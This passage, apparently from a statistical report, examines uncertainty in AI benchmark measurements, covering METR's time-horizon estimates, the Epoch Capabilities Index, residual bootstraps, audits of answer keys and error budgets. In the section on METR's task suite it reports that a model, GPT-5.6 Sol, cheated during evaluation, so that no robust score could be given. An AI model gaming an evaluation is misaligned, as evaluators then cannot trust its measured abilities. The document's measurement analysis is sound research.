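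A claim that progress sped up in 2025 is much more sensitive to errors in the longest tasks than a claim about the trend since 2019. Kwa concedes this point, which a colleague, Tom Cunningham, raised. The horizon doubled about 7.7 times between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. Applying the noise correction to Opus 4.6 alone removes 0.64 of a doubling, which lengthens the average doubling time by 9%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled only 3.6 times, so the same correction lengthens the doubling time by 22%. Most long tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in guessing their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration.

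METR's revision of the suite gives the best idea of how large such a distortion might be. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This is barely inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, even though that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, a difference that resampling the old tasks could not have included.

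The direction of any remaining bias is uncertain. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short, and the true pace of progress would be faster than METR's estimate.

Similar trends on other benchmarks offer some support, but they are not fully independent. A critic writing on the news site Transformer objects that many of those benchmarks also rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans, and that AI developers train heavily for all of them. If the guesses are wrong in the same way, comparing the benchmarks would not reveal the error.

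### After the tasks ran out

By May 2026, METR's task suite could barely measure the strongest models. METR added a notice to its results page that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were at least 16 hours long. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR normally has people review suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary, and the bootstrap holds those decisions fixed too.

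Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should reduce the sampling error for the strongest models. But few people can be timed on a task that takes weeks, so the results may depend even more on estimated task lengths.

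Difficulty may also not keep rising with task length in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could flatten again beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and that a straight-line fit would not detect this. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide, while a month-long software project usually breaks down into smaller pieces. A model that can reliably do each piece might therefore complete the whole project, and its time horizon would then jump without a matching jump in ability.

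## The Epoch Capabilities Index: resampling residuals when items are not available

METR can redraw its tasks because it has each model's result on every task. Most published benchmark results are totals, such as 72% on a mathematics test, with no record of which items the model got right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from such totals. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, so people can compare models that were never run on the same benchmarks. The record in November 2026 was 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

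When item-level results are unavailable, an analyst cannot use the item bootstrap but can fit a model to the total scores and resample its residuals, the gaps between the observed and fitted scores.

### One curve for each benchmark

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the formula behind the index. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

p = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

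C is the model's capability, the number Epoch publishes. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model with C equal to D should score 50%. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise as C passes D.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 better, but it covers a narrower range. Its scores rise from 20% to 80% within about 13 index points, compared with about 35 for WeirdML.

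The fit estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven per model. The predictions stay the same if a constant is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is multiplied by a positive constant and every α is divided by it. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

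Ho and colleagues find that a single number predicts a model's scores fairly well, though they accept that it cannot fully describe the model. When they left scores out of the fit and predicted them, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 10 points.

### Building a residual bootstrap

The residual bootstrap comes from regression, and Efron's 1979 paper on the bootstrap already included it. In a regression of crop yield on fertiliser, for example, the analyst keeps the fertiliser amounts and the fitted line, shuffles the gaps around the line to create new yields, and fits the line again. The same idea works for the index:

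1. Fit the curves and write down the predicted score p for every score y in the table.
2. Take each gap, r = y − p.
3. Divide each gap by √(p(1 − p)), because gaps shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%.
4. For every place in the table, draw one of these rescaled gaps with replacement. Multiply it by √(p(1 − p)) for its new place and add it to the predicted score there.
5. Fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes again, and reset the two fixed points.
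6. Repeat this a few thousand times. For a 90% interval, take the 5th and 95th percentiles of each model's C.

Step 3 matters more for strong models. Suppose a model scores 56% where the fit predicts 50%. Adding that gap of six percentage points unchanged to a predicted score of 95% would give 101%. The rescaled gap is 0.06/0.5 = 0.12, which becomes 0.12 × 0.218 = 0.026 at the 95% prediction, for a score of 97.6%.

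Resampling the residuals keeps every model and benchmark in the table. Resampling the 1,324 scores themselves would drop a model with only four scores from about 2% of the resamples and leave it with one or two scores in many others.

This requires the stronger assumption that the rescaled gaps are exchangeable across the whole table. That is doubtful if some benchmarks are noisier than others, so it is better to also divide each gap by its benchmark's noise level. The fitted gaps are also a little too small, because the fit uses 253 free parameters to match 1,324 scores. Multiplying the gaps by √(1,324/1,071) ≈ 1.11 corrects this on average, though models with very few scores need a larger correction.

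Resampling residuals does not require them to follow a normal distribution, which is useful here because Ho and colleagues got mixed results when they tested theirs for normality.

### How Epoch calculates its intervals

Epoch has described two interval methods in detail, and neither is a residual bootstrap. For the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability away from its fitted value until the loss, which the fit minimises, had risen by 5%. They used the size of that move as the error bar.

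Ignoring a small penalty term in the fit, the loss L is the sum of all the squared gaps. Moving one model's C by a small amount h, with everything else fixed, adds about h² × Σ[α p(1 − p)]², where the sum runs over that model's benchmarks. Setting this equal to 0.05L gives

h = √( 0.05L / Σ[α p(1 − p)]² ).

The usual standard error uses L/1,071 instead of 0.05L, so h is √(0.05 × 1,071) ≈ 7.3 standard errors. The 5% rule tests sensitivity and has no stated confidence level. Its bars would widen relative to the standard error if the table contained more scores.

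The current index uses a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presented as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. It starts with wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty and reports a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the plausible values of C. Each benchmark has its own noise level σ_b, and the standard deviation of a score around its prediction is

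2σ_b√(p(1 − p)).

This equals σ_b at a predicted score of 50% and shrinks towards the ends. With the benchmark's difficulty and slope held fixed, the standard error of a model's capability is then roughly

SE(C) ≈ 1 / √( Σ α_b² p(1 − p) / (4σ_b²) ).

A benchmark narrows the interval most when its slope is steep, its scores have little noise, and the model scores near 50% on it. A benchmark on which the model scores 99% narrows it very little. The full Bayesian interval is somewhat wider because it also accounts for uncertainty in the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes.

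Epoch AI also used a bootstrap to analyze the index's trend, based on data from 1 September 2026. It refit the trend in "500 ECI bootstrap samples" but did not specify what was resampled.

The residual bootstrap, the 5% rule and the Bayesian model all base their interval widths on the same residuals, the gaps between the observed scores and the fitted curves. The bootstrap resamples them, the 5% rule sums their squares to get L, and the Bayesian model uses them to estimate σ_b. Doubling every residual without moving the fitted curves would make all three intervals about twice as wide, but an error that doesn't change the residuals can't widen any of the intervals.

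### Inflated scores become capability

Suppose a developer trains a model for tests, and this raises its expected score on every benchmark to what a model with δ more capability would get. The expected score becomes

σ(α_b((C_m + δ) − D_b)).

This is the formula for a model with true capability C_m + δ and no special training. The two models have the same distribution of scores on every benchmark, so no analysis of the scores can tell them apart. The fit raises the estimate of C, the quantity the index reports, by δ and leaves the gaps unchanged. Similarly, in the earlier proof for a plain mean, a shared shift moved the interval without changing its width.

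An example with three benchmarks shows this in numbers. The first two are WeirdML and ARC-AGI with their real slopes and difficulties, and the third is invented, with α = 0.12 and D = 155. The benchmarks are equally noisy. If the fit weights each squared gap by 1/(p(1 − p)) to allow for the shrinking noise, it chooses C so that

Σ α_b r_b = 0.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Third benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
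| Predicted score at C = 150 | 59.1% | 72.4% | 35.4% |
| Recorded score | 65.1% | 68.4% | 38.4% |
| Gap, in points | +6 | −4 | +3 |
| Predicted score at C = 153 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 44.0% |
| Recorded score after training for tests | 70.7% | 79.1% | 47.0% |
| Gap, in points | +6 | −4 | +3 |

Before the special training, the fit gives C = 150, because 0.08 × 6 − 0.21 × 4 + 0.12 × 3 = 0. The training then raises the three scores by 5.6, 10.7 and 8.6 points, the same amounts that a three-point increase in capability would. At C = 153 the gaps are the same as before, so the sum is again zero and the fit gives C = 153.

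With σ_b at 10 points, the 90% interval is 150 ± 2.8 before the training and 153 ± 3.1 after it. The interval widens slightly because ARC-AGI is closer to its ceiling at 153 and therefore less informative, as it would be for a model whose true capability was 153. If the true capability is 150, intervals shifted by this inflation would contain it about 52% of the time instead of 90%. With four benchmarks of each type instead of one, the half-width would fall to about 1.6 points and the coverage to 6%.

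If every model gained the same δ, including the two that fix the scale, the published index would not change. Inflation distorts the index when some models have more of it than others, and it would distort the trend if newer models had more than older ones.

Faults in a benchmark are much less harmful. If a badly worded prompt makes one benchmark harder for every model in the same way that a higher D would, the fit raises D and leaves every C unchanged. Answer-key errors fit this pattern less well, because they lower the highest score a model can reach, while the fitted curve continues to 100%. Many faults that would bias a score on a single benchmark therefore need not bias the index, as long as they affect all models alike.

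The choice of scores for the table can also raise C without any visible sign. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, and it reduces the problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. When a model had results from several test settings in the 2025 data, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which favours models tested in more settings.

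### How large could the inflation be?

The only way to detect such inflation is to compare benchmarks that developers train for with ones they don't. Ho and colleagues tried this with benchmarks from 2024 or later. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever reported a score on it, then fitted capabilities separately on nine such benchmarks and on ten others.

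Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimised set, averaged over models and choices of the benchmark that fixed the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on the paper's scale, so 0.12 units is about 3 points on the published index. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 3 points is about eleven weeks of progress.

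The difference was not statistically significant. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the choices made. This is weak evidence either way, because the test could easily have missed an effect of a few points, and averaging over all models could hide a large effect for one developer. Reporting a score is also only a rough indicator that a developer trained for the test. If practice on reported benchmarks helps equally on unreported ones, the comparison would show no difference, however large the inflation.

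Epoch suspects that the problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Its FAQ cites "some evidence" that they are tuned more heavily to benchmarks than closed models are. If so, the index understates how far they trail closed models.

Unequal score inflation could hide part of the gap between two models released in November 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, has an index of 146.1, with an interval from 143.6 to 147.5. GPT-5.1, a closed model released a week later, has an index of 149.6, with an interval from 148.6 to 150.8. The gap of 3.5 points is about three months of progress at the recent rate. Nobody has measured the inflation for these two models, but if the open model's scores contained three more points of it than the closed model's, the true gap would be 6.5 points, or between five and six months. The reported intervals would be the same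 in either case.

### Errors that affect some benchmarks

Training usually helps more on some tests than on others. Suppose the training in the three-benchmark example had raised only the ARC-AGI score, from 72.4% to 83.1%, with no random gaps. The fit would put C at 151.7, because ARC-AGI's steep slope gives it most of the weight. The remaining gaps would be about −3 points on WeirdML, +4 on ARC-AGI and −5 on the third benchmark.

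More than half of the apparent gain has gone into C, and the rest is left in the gaps. With ordinary noise of 10 points, nobody would notice gaps that small for a single model, but they become visible when many models from one developer have the same pattern.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports such a pattern, found by searching for the main directions in which the scores vary. The first direction accounted for about half the variance and, much like C, gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weight to tests of agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weight to video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (−0.26). The five models highest on the second direction were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the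 name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The analysis had to fill in missing scores from the most similar cases, which may have strengthened the pattern. But Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern directly in their residuals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can recognise places in images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

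These differences may reflect real skills rather than errors in any single score, but they make the index's ranking depend on the choice of benchmarks. Adding more tests of agents would raise Claude models relative to Gemini models. The gaps on those tests would tend to have the same sign, so an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

### When one benchmark counts twice

Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty almost doubles its weight, because the fit counts each half as a separate benchmark even though the split adds no information.

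Suppose three equally informative benchmarks, taken alone, imply capabilities of 146, 150 and 154, each with a standard error of 3 points. Their average is 150, with a standard error of 3/√3 ≈ 1.7. If we split the third benchmark in two, and its error comes from something both halves share, such as the skill it tests, then each half implies 154 and the average of the four estimates is 151.

A method that treats the four results as independent gives a standard error of 3/√4 = 1.5. The actual one is

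3 × √(¼² + ¼² + ½²) ≈ 1.8.

The reported interval is now narrower even though the estimate is less precise, so the interval's coverage falls from 90% to 82%. A real index rarely contains two halves of the same test, but it can contain closely related tests. Epoch's data, for example, include FrontierMath's first three tiers and its fourth tier as separate benchmarks. Including both is reasonable because they differ in difficulty, but training on similar mathematics could raise a model's scores on both.

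### Redrawing gaps in blocks

A residual bootstrap can allow for related gaps by sorting them into blocks and redrawing whole blocks, just as the cluster bootstrap keeps related items together. The blocks seldom have the same shape, because each developer's models have taken different tests, so one block often cannot take another's place. A simpler version, the wild cluster bootstrap, leaves every gap in its place and randomly either keeps or reverses the signs of all the gaps in each block.

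For example, a Claude model might have scores on eight equally informative benchmarks, with gaps of +6 points on four tests of agents and −6 on four other tests. If the analyst randomly reverses the sign of each gap independently, the average gap has a standard deviation of 6/√8 = 2.1 points. If the analyst instead reverses the signs in two blocks, one for the tests of agents and one for the other tests, the standard deviation is 6/√2 = 4.2 points, so the interval for C is twice as wide.

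Grouping by benchmark is useful for comparisons, because it reverses all models' gaps on a benchmark together and so preserves the similarity between models. Two Claude models tend to have the same pattern of gaps, so the difference between them is more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Grouping hardly changes the interval for a single model, since each model usually has only one score per benchmark. If a benchmark has been split in two, putting both halves in one block also restores the right interval width, but the benchmark still has double weight.

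Grouping by developer does not account for training for tests, though it seems the natural way to do so. In the three-benchmark example, reversing all the model's gaps at once gives −6, +4 and −3. Their weighted sum is still zero, so the new fit returns C = 150 again. The same happens for every model in the developer's block, so the interval has zero width if the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes stay fixed. The fit has already moved everything a model's results have in common into C, so the gaps only record how those results differ between benchmarks.

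A finer grouping, such as one developer's results on one kind of task, avoids this collapse and picks up patterns like Claudiness. But it leaves few blocks. The two in the Claude example allow only four combinations of signs, two of which leave the average unchanged. The analyst also has to choose the blocks, and will miss any relationship between results in different blocks. No grouping can recover inflation that is equal across all the benchmarks.

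### Is one factor enough?

Two papers from 2026 tested the assumption of a single capability on other leaderboards. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. Its main tests used 96 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

A standard test for the number of factors, which keeps only those stronger than random data would produce, found just one. But three factors predicted better than one when Zhu hid each work benchmark in turn and used linear methods to predict its scores from the other eleven. Using three reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, one factor did better than three.

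The improvement is modest, and the interval may be too narrow because some of the 96 configurations are the same model at different settings. The result still matters for resampling, because a second factor too weak to pass a formal test can make gaps on similar benchmarks correlated.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for item-level results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. A single general factor separated right from wrong answers in held-out data with an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the AUC to 0.95. None of the six removed all the non-random error.

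They also found that information about who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than its architecture did. Many entries were modified versions of the same few base models, so a residual bootstrap that resampled their residuals one at a time would give intervals that are too narrow.

Both studies support using one number as a summary, with an interval that allows for related gaps, but they do not establish what the number measures. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index, but newer models are better at almost everything, which raises such correlations. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained half the variance of the main factor.

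The Claudiness analysis offers two explanations for a dominant factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves all their scores, or developers may be working on many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. The second explanation resembles the case in the proof, where broad training for tests raises every score as a gain in C would. The analysis suggests checking whether an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill follows the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which skills are unusual for a model.

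## Methods for including shared error in a reported interval

Resampling cannot reveal an error that all the scores share, so an evaluator needs information from outside the scores to include that error in an interval. This information can come from expert checks of some of the marks, a limit on how many items could be faulty, additional versions of the test, or errors found in similar tests.

### Auditing a random sample

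Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 items and a model scores 88%, with a half-width of 0.9 points. Experts check the marks on 500 randomly chosen items. They find 20 right answers marked wrong (4%) and five wrong answers marked right (1%). The marks in the sample are three points too low on average, so the evaluator adds three points to the full score:

corrected score = s̄ + (1/m) Σ (tᵢ − sᵢ) = 88% + 3% = 91%.

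Here sᵢ is the recorded mark on item i, tᵢ is the mark it should have, and the sum runs over the m audited items. Statisticians call this the difference estimator. Its standard error has one term for the choice of the n items and one for the audit:

SE² = Var(s)/n + Var(t − s)/m = 0.1056/5,000 + 0.0491/500.

That gives a standard error of 1.09 points and a half-width of 2.1. Adding the two terms assumes they are independent, but they are not quite, because the audited items are among the 5,000. Accounting for this overlap gives the exact half-width, 2.0.

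Most of this uncertainty comes from the audit. Testing the model on 50,000 items instead of 5,000 would narrow the interval only from 2.1 points to 2.0, while auditing 2,000 items instead of 500 would narrow it to about 1.3.

A correction can also make a score less accurate. If the marks were only half a point too low, the uncorrected score would have a typical error of 0.7 points, and correcting it with an audit this noisy would raise the error to 1.1 points. The correction would still bring the interval's coverage to its nominal level, from about 81% without it.

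Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to automated grading. A language model grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and the average gap between the two sets of grades corrects the model's average. A refined version gives the automatic grades less weight when they track the human ones poorly. In the example, a weight of about 0.66 would bring the half-width down to 1.8 points. Using only the 500 human grades would give 2.5 points, so the other 4,500 grades help moderately.

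Researchers can reuse an audit of an answer key for many models, because once experts have settled the right answer to an item, anyone can re-mark every model's response to it. Checking a judge takes more work, since people have to read each new model's answers.

This method treats the experts' verdicts as correct, but experts can be wrong. Those who audited MMLU, for example, agreed only moderately about which Virology questions were faulty. If the experts share a misconception with the people who wrote the key, the correction leaves the resulting errors in place. An audit of marks also can't detect contamination, because a memorised answer is still correct. When errors are rare, a small audit may find none, which makes the estimated audit term zero. But finding no errors in 500 items only shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.6%.

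### Checking suspicious items more often

Auditors can give some items a higher chance of selection than others if they know those chances and weight the results accordingly. Suppose a search for items on which several models' answers differ from the key flags 500 of the 5,000, and these contain 210 of the 250 errors. The best split of 500 checks is then about 200 flagged items and 300 others, so each flagged item in the audit represents 2.5 items and each of the others represents 15. The half-width of the corrected score's interval falls from 2.1 points to about 1.5, for the same amount of expert time. Without the weights, the audit would greatly overstate the error rate, because flagged items contain more errors and are overrepresented in the sample.

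Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed a version of this that updates its choices as the audit proceeds. Their main data were 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, whose labels affect payments for conservation. The submitted labels implied a biodiversity score 65% higher than the experts' corrections did. To estimate the share of wrong labels to within two points at 95.5% confidence, the method needed a median of 603 checks. A standard formula that makes no assumptions about the data needed 4,154, and the usual normal approximation needed 1,481, assuming the true variance was known. On two of the other three data sets, however, the normal approximation needed fewer checks than the new method.

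The method's intervals also stay valid if the auditor looks at the results after every check and stops once the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee if the auditor stops this way. For an AI benchmark, the evaluator would still have to add the error from the choice of items, because Lin and colleagues' intervals describe only the data set being audited.

### Moving each end outward

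Sometimes an evaluator can limit the number of faulty items without knowing which marks are wrong. If at most a fraction e of the items is faulty, the faults can't move the average by more than e. The interval

s̄ − h − e to s̄ + h + e,

where h is the ordinary half-width, then has at least its stated coverage, apart from the usual approximations. With a score of 88%, a half-width of 0.9 and e = 5%, it runs from 82.1% to 93.9%.

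Knowing the direction of the errors can narrow the interval. If at most 4% of marks are too low and at most 1% are too high, the interval shrinks to 86.1–92.9%. For scores near 100%, the upper end matters little, because corrections can add at most two points to a score of 98%.

These bounds need very little data, but they are pessimistic and do not shrink as the test grows. The audit in the example found 25 faulty marks in 500, which puts the upper limit for e at about 7%, again with 95% confidence. An interval based on that limit would be 80.1–95.9%, nearly four times as wide as the corrected one, and its guaranteed coverage would be only 90% because the limit may be wrong. A random audit is therefore better used to correct the score. Bounds are more useful for a handful of items that nobody can settle. Yue and Vance's six unresolved MMLU questions could move a score by at most 0.11 points.

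Faults in the answer key can change the difference between two models' scores by up to 2e, twice the most they can change a single score. An item that favours model A under the faulty key may favour model B under the right one, which changes the difference by two marks. With e at 1.4%, a lead of less than 2.8 points could disappear even before allowing for sampling error. That would require nearly every fault to help the same model, which is unlikely unless the model has learned the key.

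Contamination is harder to bound. A model could have seen every item on a public test, so the only safe value of e is 100%.

### Building the test several times

Instead of one test with 5,000 items, developers could build five separate versions with 1,000 items each. Suppose a model scores 86%, 88%, 91%, 87% and 88% on them. With K versions, the variance between their scores is

S² = Σ (s̄ₖ − s̄)² / (K − 1) = 14/4 = 3.5,

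so the standard deviation is 1.9 points. Drawing different items accounts for about 1.0 point of this. Subtracting the variances leaves √(3.5 − 1.06) ≈ 1.6 points for differences in how the versions were built. The standard error of the overall average is S/√K = 0.84 points. With only five versions, the evaluator should multiply this by 2.78, from the t distribution, instead of 1.96. The result is 88% ± 2.3, while an item bootstrap of all 5,000 items would give ± 0.9.

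The main difficulty is that K is usually very small. With two versions, the multiplier is 12.7, which makes the interval so wide that it is almost useless. ImageNet and GSM8K each had one careful rebuild, which could show that scores shifted but provides little evidence about how much a third version would differ.

Rebuilding a test takes much less work when a program writes the questions. In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a test of sign-language translation ten times. A language model reads a human translation of each signed sentence and writes multiple-choice questions about it. The same model then answers the questions using only a translation system's output, and the system's score is the share the model gets right. The group tested six systems on 641 sentences in German sign language and 1,175 in Chinese sign language.

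Using a new question bank typically moved a system's score by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Redrawing the sentences with the questions held fixed gave half-widths of 1.4 to 2.7 points. Measured by standard error, the choice of sentences mattered three to nine times as much as the choice of questions. For CiCo, one of the German systems, the standard error is 1.31 points from the sentences and 0.34 points from the questions. Including the error from the questions widens the half-width only from 2.6 to 2.7 points.

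This is good evidence that construction error can be the smaller part, though about three quarters of the questions in one bank also appeared in the next. If the questions contribute independent errors, entirely new banks would have varied about twice as much, and the sentences would still be the larger source of variation. A more serious limitation is that the same language model, with the same prompts, wrote all ten banks and answered the questions. If it consistently misinterprets some expression in German weather forecasts, every bank contains that error. The scores would then be consistent but wrong, like the thermometer in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* that always reads two degrees too high. A larger change in method can have a much larger effect. On ImageNet, the rule for selecting photographs moved the average score by 14 points.

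### Agents in different software

For agents, the software harness around the model, also called a scaffold, can play the role of a version. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks to see whether rankings would survive a change of scaffold. They write the reliability of a model ranking as

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i·n_a)).

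The numerator, σ²_M, is the variance of lasting differences between models. The other terms are the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, the variance from some models doing better with particular scaffolds (σ²_MA), and leftover noise. The number of tasks is n_i, and the number of scaffolds is n_a. The formula omits the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, because that effect doesn't change the models' order. As tasks are added, the task and noise terms shrink toward zero, but the scaffold term stays the same. If σ²_MA is as large as σ²_M and there are two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½) ≈ 0.67, however many tasks are added.

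In their data, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. A company choosing a finished product can therefore trust these leaderboards more than someone who wants to know which model is best in general.

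The projected reliability of rankings across many kinds of agent task rose from 0.44 to 0.75 when the same number of tasks came from nine benchmarks instead of one. The scaffold estimates are less well supported than the general argument, because six of the nine benchmarks in the main data had only two scaffolds and the other three had three.

### An error budget

Laboratories that measure physical quantities often know about errors that they can't estimate by repeating the measurement. They list every source in an error budget, give each one a standard uncertainty, and combine them by the root sum of squares:

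u = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_k²).

Some entries come from data and others from judgement. If someone judges that an error is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of width w, its standard uncertainty is w/√12.

A budget for the audited benchmark might look like this:

| Source | Basis | Standard uncertainty, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Formula for 5,000 items | 0.46 |
| Wrong marks | Audit of 500 items | 0.99 |
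| Prompt wording | Spread between wordings on similar tests | 1.00 |
| Contamination | Judged to add 0 to 3 points | 0.87 |
| Total | Root sum of squares | 1.72 |

The contamination entry also lowers the score from 91% to 89.5%, because its midpoint is 1.5 points. The 95% interval is ± 3.4 points. The item bootstrap measures only the variance from the choice of items, which is 7% of the total.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If all four were perfectly correlated, the total would be 3.3 points instead of 1.7. The larger problem is that the entries based on judgment may be little better than guesses. A developer promoting a new model has a reason to guess low on contamination, and nobody can prove the guess wrong from the scores.

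### Calibrating a budget with past errors

Election researchers can use past polling errors, instead of guesses, to estimate how far off a poll might be. A poll's margin of error covers the choice of respondents, much as the item bootstrap covers the choice of items. It leaves out mistakes about who will vote and the tendency of some groups not to answer. After the election, researchers can measure the total error by comparing the poll with the result.

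*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) did this with 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level US races between 1998 and 2014.

| Office | Typical error | Error expected from sampling | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average error shared by a race's polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
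| President | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

Across the three offices, the typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most published margins implied. Some of the excess was specific to individual polls, partly because pollsters often leave the effect of weighting out of their margins. But a large part was shared by all the polls of a race, so averaging more polls doesn't remove it.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters use such historical averages in their margins. For Senate polls, the missing component is √(3.7² − 2.0²) ≈ 3.1 points. Including it widens the margin for an 800-person poll from 3.5 points to 7.0, so doubling the margin works in this case. For a poll of 3,200 people, the ordinary margin is 1.7 points and the full one is 6.3. Doubling would give only 3.5, which is too small because the extra error does not shrink as the number of respondents grows.

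In a discussion below *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the survey statistician Raphael Nishimura objected that large polls of volunteers often have bigger total errors than small, carefully drawn samples, although their stated margins are smaller. A co-author of the polling study agreed that treating the factor of two as a general rule is "problematic". A follow-up in *Survey Statistics* adds that the factor depends on how a poll selects its respondents. Most benchmarks are not random samples either, so there is no reason to expect their intervals to be too narrow by any fixed factor.

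Estimates of shared polling bias depend on the method, even when polls can be checked against election results. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) used a more flexible model and concluded that earlier estimates of this bias were too extreme by 10% for presidential races and 25% for Senate races.

AI benchmarks have no equivalent of an election result to check scores against. The nearest substitutes are audits and rebuilt tests, but there are few of them. Researchers also tend to audit or rebuild a test when they suspect a problem, so the average published shift in scores would probably be too high for an ordinary benchmark. Calibrating an error budget would require audits of randomly chosen benchmarks.

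### One interval or several?

The argument for combining all sources of error in one interval is that readers will treat the interval as the total error whatever it includes. Few leaderboard readers will find an appendix warning about errors in the answer key and work out how those errors affect a score of "88% ± 0.9". Pollsters have long added a general note about other sources of error, but Shirani-Mehr and colleagues argue that pollsters should quantify those errors instead.

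Keeping the parts separate matters most when people compare models. Suppose two models took the test in the example, one leads by three points, and they disagree on 17% of the items, as in the earlier paired example. The paired half-width is 1.1 points, so the lead is clear. If each model instead has a merged interval of ± 3.4 points, the intervals overlap widely and the lead looks like noise, although much of the error in them may affect both models equally. Similarly, a constant bias in polls cancels when someone tracks a candidate's support over time, even if each poll is several points off.

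Merging the budget's entries into one interval also hides which further work would most reduce the error. More items would reduce the first entry, more audits the second, and more prompt wordings the third. Readers may also disagree with an entry that was set by judgment. A reader who thinks the contamination range should be 0 to 6 points can redo the calculation only if the entries are published.

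These arguments don't conflict much in practice, because an evaluator can publish the components together with their total. The audited score could appear as "91%, ± 0.9 from the choice of items and ± 1.9 from the audit, ± 2.1 in total". A comparison of two scores needs a separate interval for the difference, which includes any shared error that does not cancel. An evaluator can reasonably leave error estimates based only on judgment out of the headline interval and state them beside it instead, but omitting them altogether treats them as zero.

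### What official guidance and toolkits ask for

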